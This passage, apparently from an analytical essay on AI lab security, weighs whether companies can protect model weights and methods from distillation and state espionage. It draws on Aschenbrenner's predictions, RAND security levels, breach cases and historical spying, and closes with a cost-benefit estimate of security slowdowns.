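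The think tank also cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. It says that even a third of this would exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers used to train R1. A third is actually 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek, which made R1, conducted less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they came to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the example answers contained. The figures are much more consistent with a large gain for MiniMax than with one for DeepSeek.

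Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without revealing its architecture or the methods that made it cheap to train, so compartments are still useful. Protecting the product itself requires checking customers, limiting use and concealing the model's reasoning better, though only refusing to sell access would protect it completely.

### Can a company hold out against a state?

Situational Awareness appeared in June 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's dismissal. It argues that AI secrets will become the United States' most important national defence secrets, and that the laboratories protect them no better than an ordinary start-up would. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He wanted basic security improvements immediately, followed by isolated data centres, government vetting, and SCIFs for all research staff. He thought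 this would work because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

Aschenbrenner also thought that a company couldn't protect its model weights alone. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority, even after an all-out private effort. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 per cent. This is one person's guess, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how the expert reached it.

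RAND expects that a company would probably need government help for some measures at the top security level, but it doesn't propose that level for every secret or, as Nevo has said, for a whole laboratory. Limiting the strictest rules to small groups would also cause fewer recruiting problems. Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

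Some people doubt that secrecy can work. Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a stolen model fits on a thumb drive, and that closed models would mainly keep the technology from everyone else. The argument suited Meta, which was giving its models away at the time. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without giving evidence, that China was already downloading the laboratories' code every night. Andreessen now sits on Cathedral's board.

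Other sceptics think companies could do much more but won't. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense, according to NDTV. Aschenbrenner calls the same incentive a tragedy of the commons. A laboratory that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown falls behind its American competitors, even if the country would benefit from all of them accepting it.

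There is strong evidence that the companies have been easy to enter. Small teams got into OpenAI and Anthropic within days in 2026, and Linwei Ding copied files at Google for almost a year. A foreign intelligence agency with 100 specialists could presumably do at least as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed the flaws those teams used, but nobody outside the companies has shown that either could now resist such an agency.

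Aschenbrenner's prediction of a leak to China has less support. The 24 months he gave for it ended in June 2026, and no public case shows that the Chinese government obtained a key breakthrough from an American laboratory in that time. Ding's thefts happened before that period, and the judge found too little evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. Chinese companies have stayed competitive, but hiring, published research, rediscovery and distillation could explain that without spying. Successful spying stays hidden, so the lack of a public case doesn't prove Aschenbrenner wrong.

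His example of trading firms is weaker than it looks. He says that firms like Jane Street keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could destroy their advantage. But two months before he published, Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, Millennium, for allegedly taking a valuable strategy. The parties settled that December. New York firms can also pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, which AI companies in California mostly cannot do.

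Government help doesn't guarantee secrecy, even though a government can investigate and punish people in ways a company can't. Los Alamos had armed guards, censored mail and the full authority of a wartime state, but at least four spies worked there. Thieves later took 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The NSA began to require two people to approve sensitive decisions only after Edward Snowden revealed PRISM and other programmes.

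The evidence also doesn't show that a state will always get in, or that protection is pointless if it does. No AI company has yet built RAND's top level of protection, so no one knows how well it would work. Delay also helps the defender. Fuchs knew less while he was in New York, and a company that keeps a method secret for six months may get most of the benefit in that time.

How much delay is justified depends on the secret. A 10 per cent slowdown sets a laboratory back about 1.2 months a year. If the laboratory makes one discovery a year like LANTERN, with a lead of 7.6 months, the measures are worth the delay if they lower the chance of losing it by at least 16 percentage points. If competitors would find the method themselves within four months, the threshold rises to 30 points. Nobody has measured how far compartments or sweeps lower that chance, so a company can't yet show that its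 measures meet either threshold. The calculation counts only the company's lead. For a technique that would help people build biological weapons, the harm to the public could justify a much larger slowdown.
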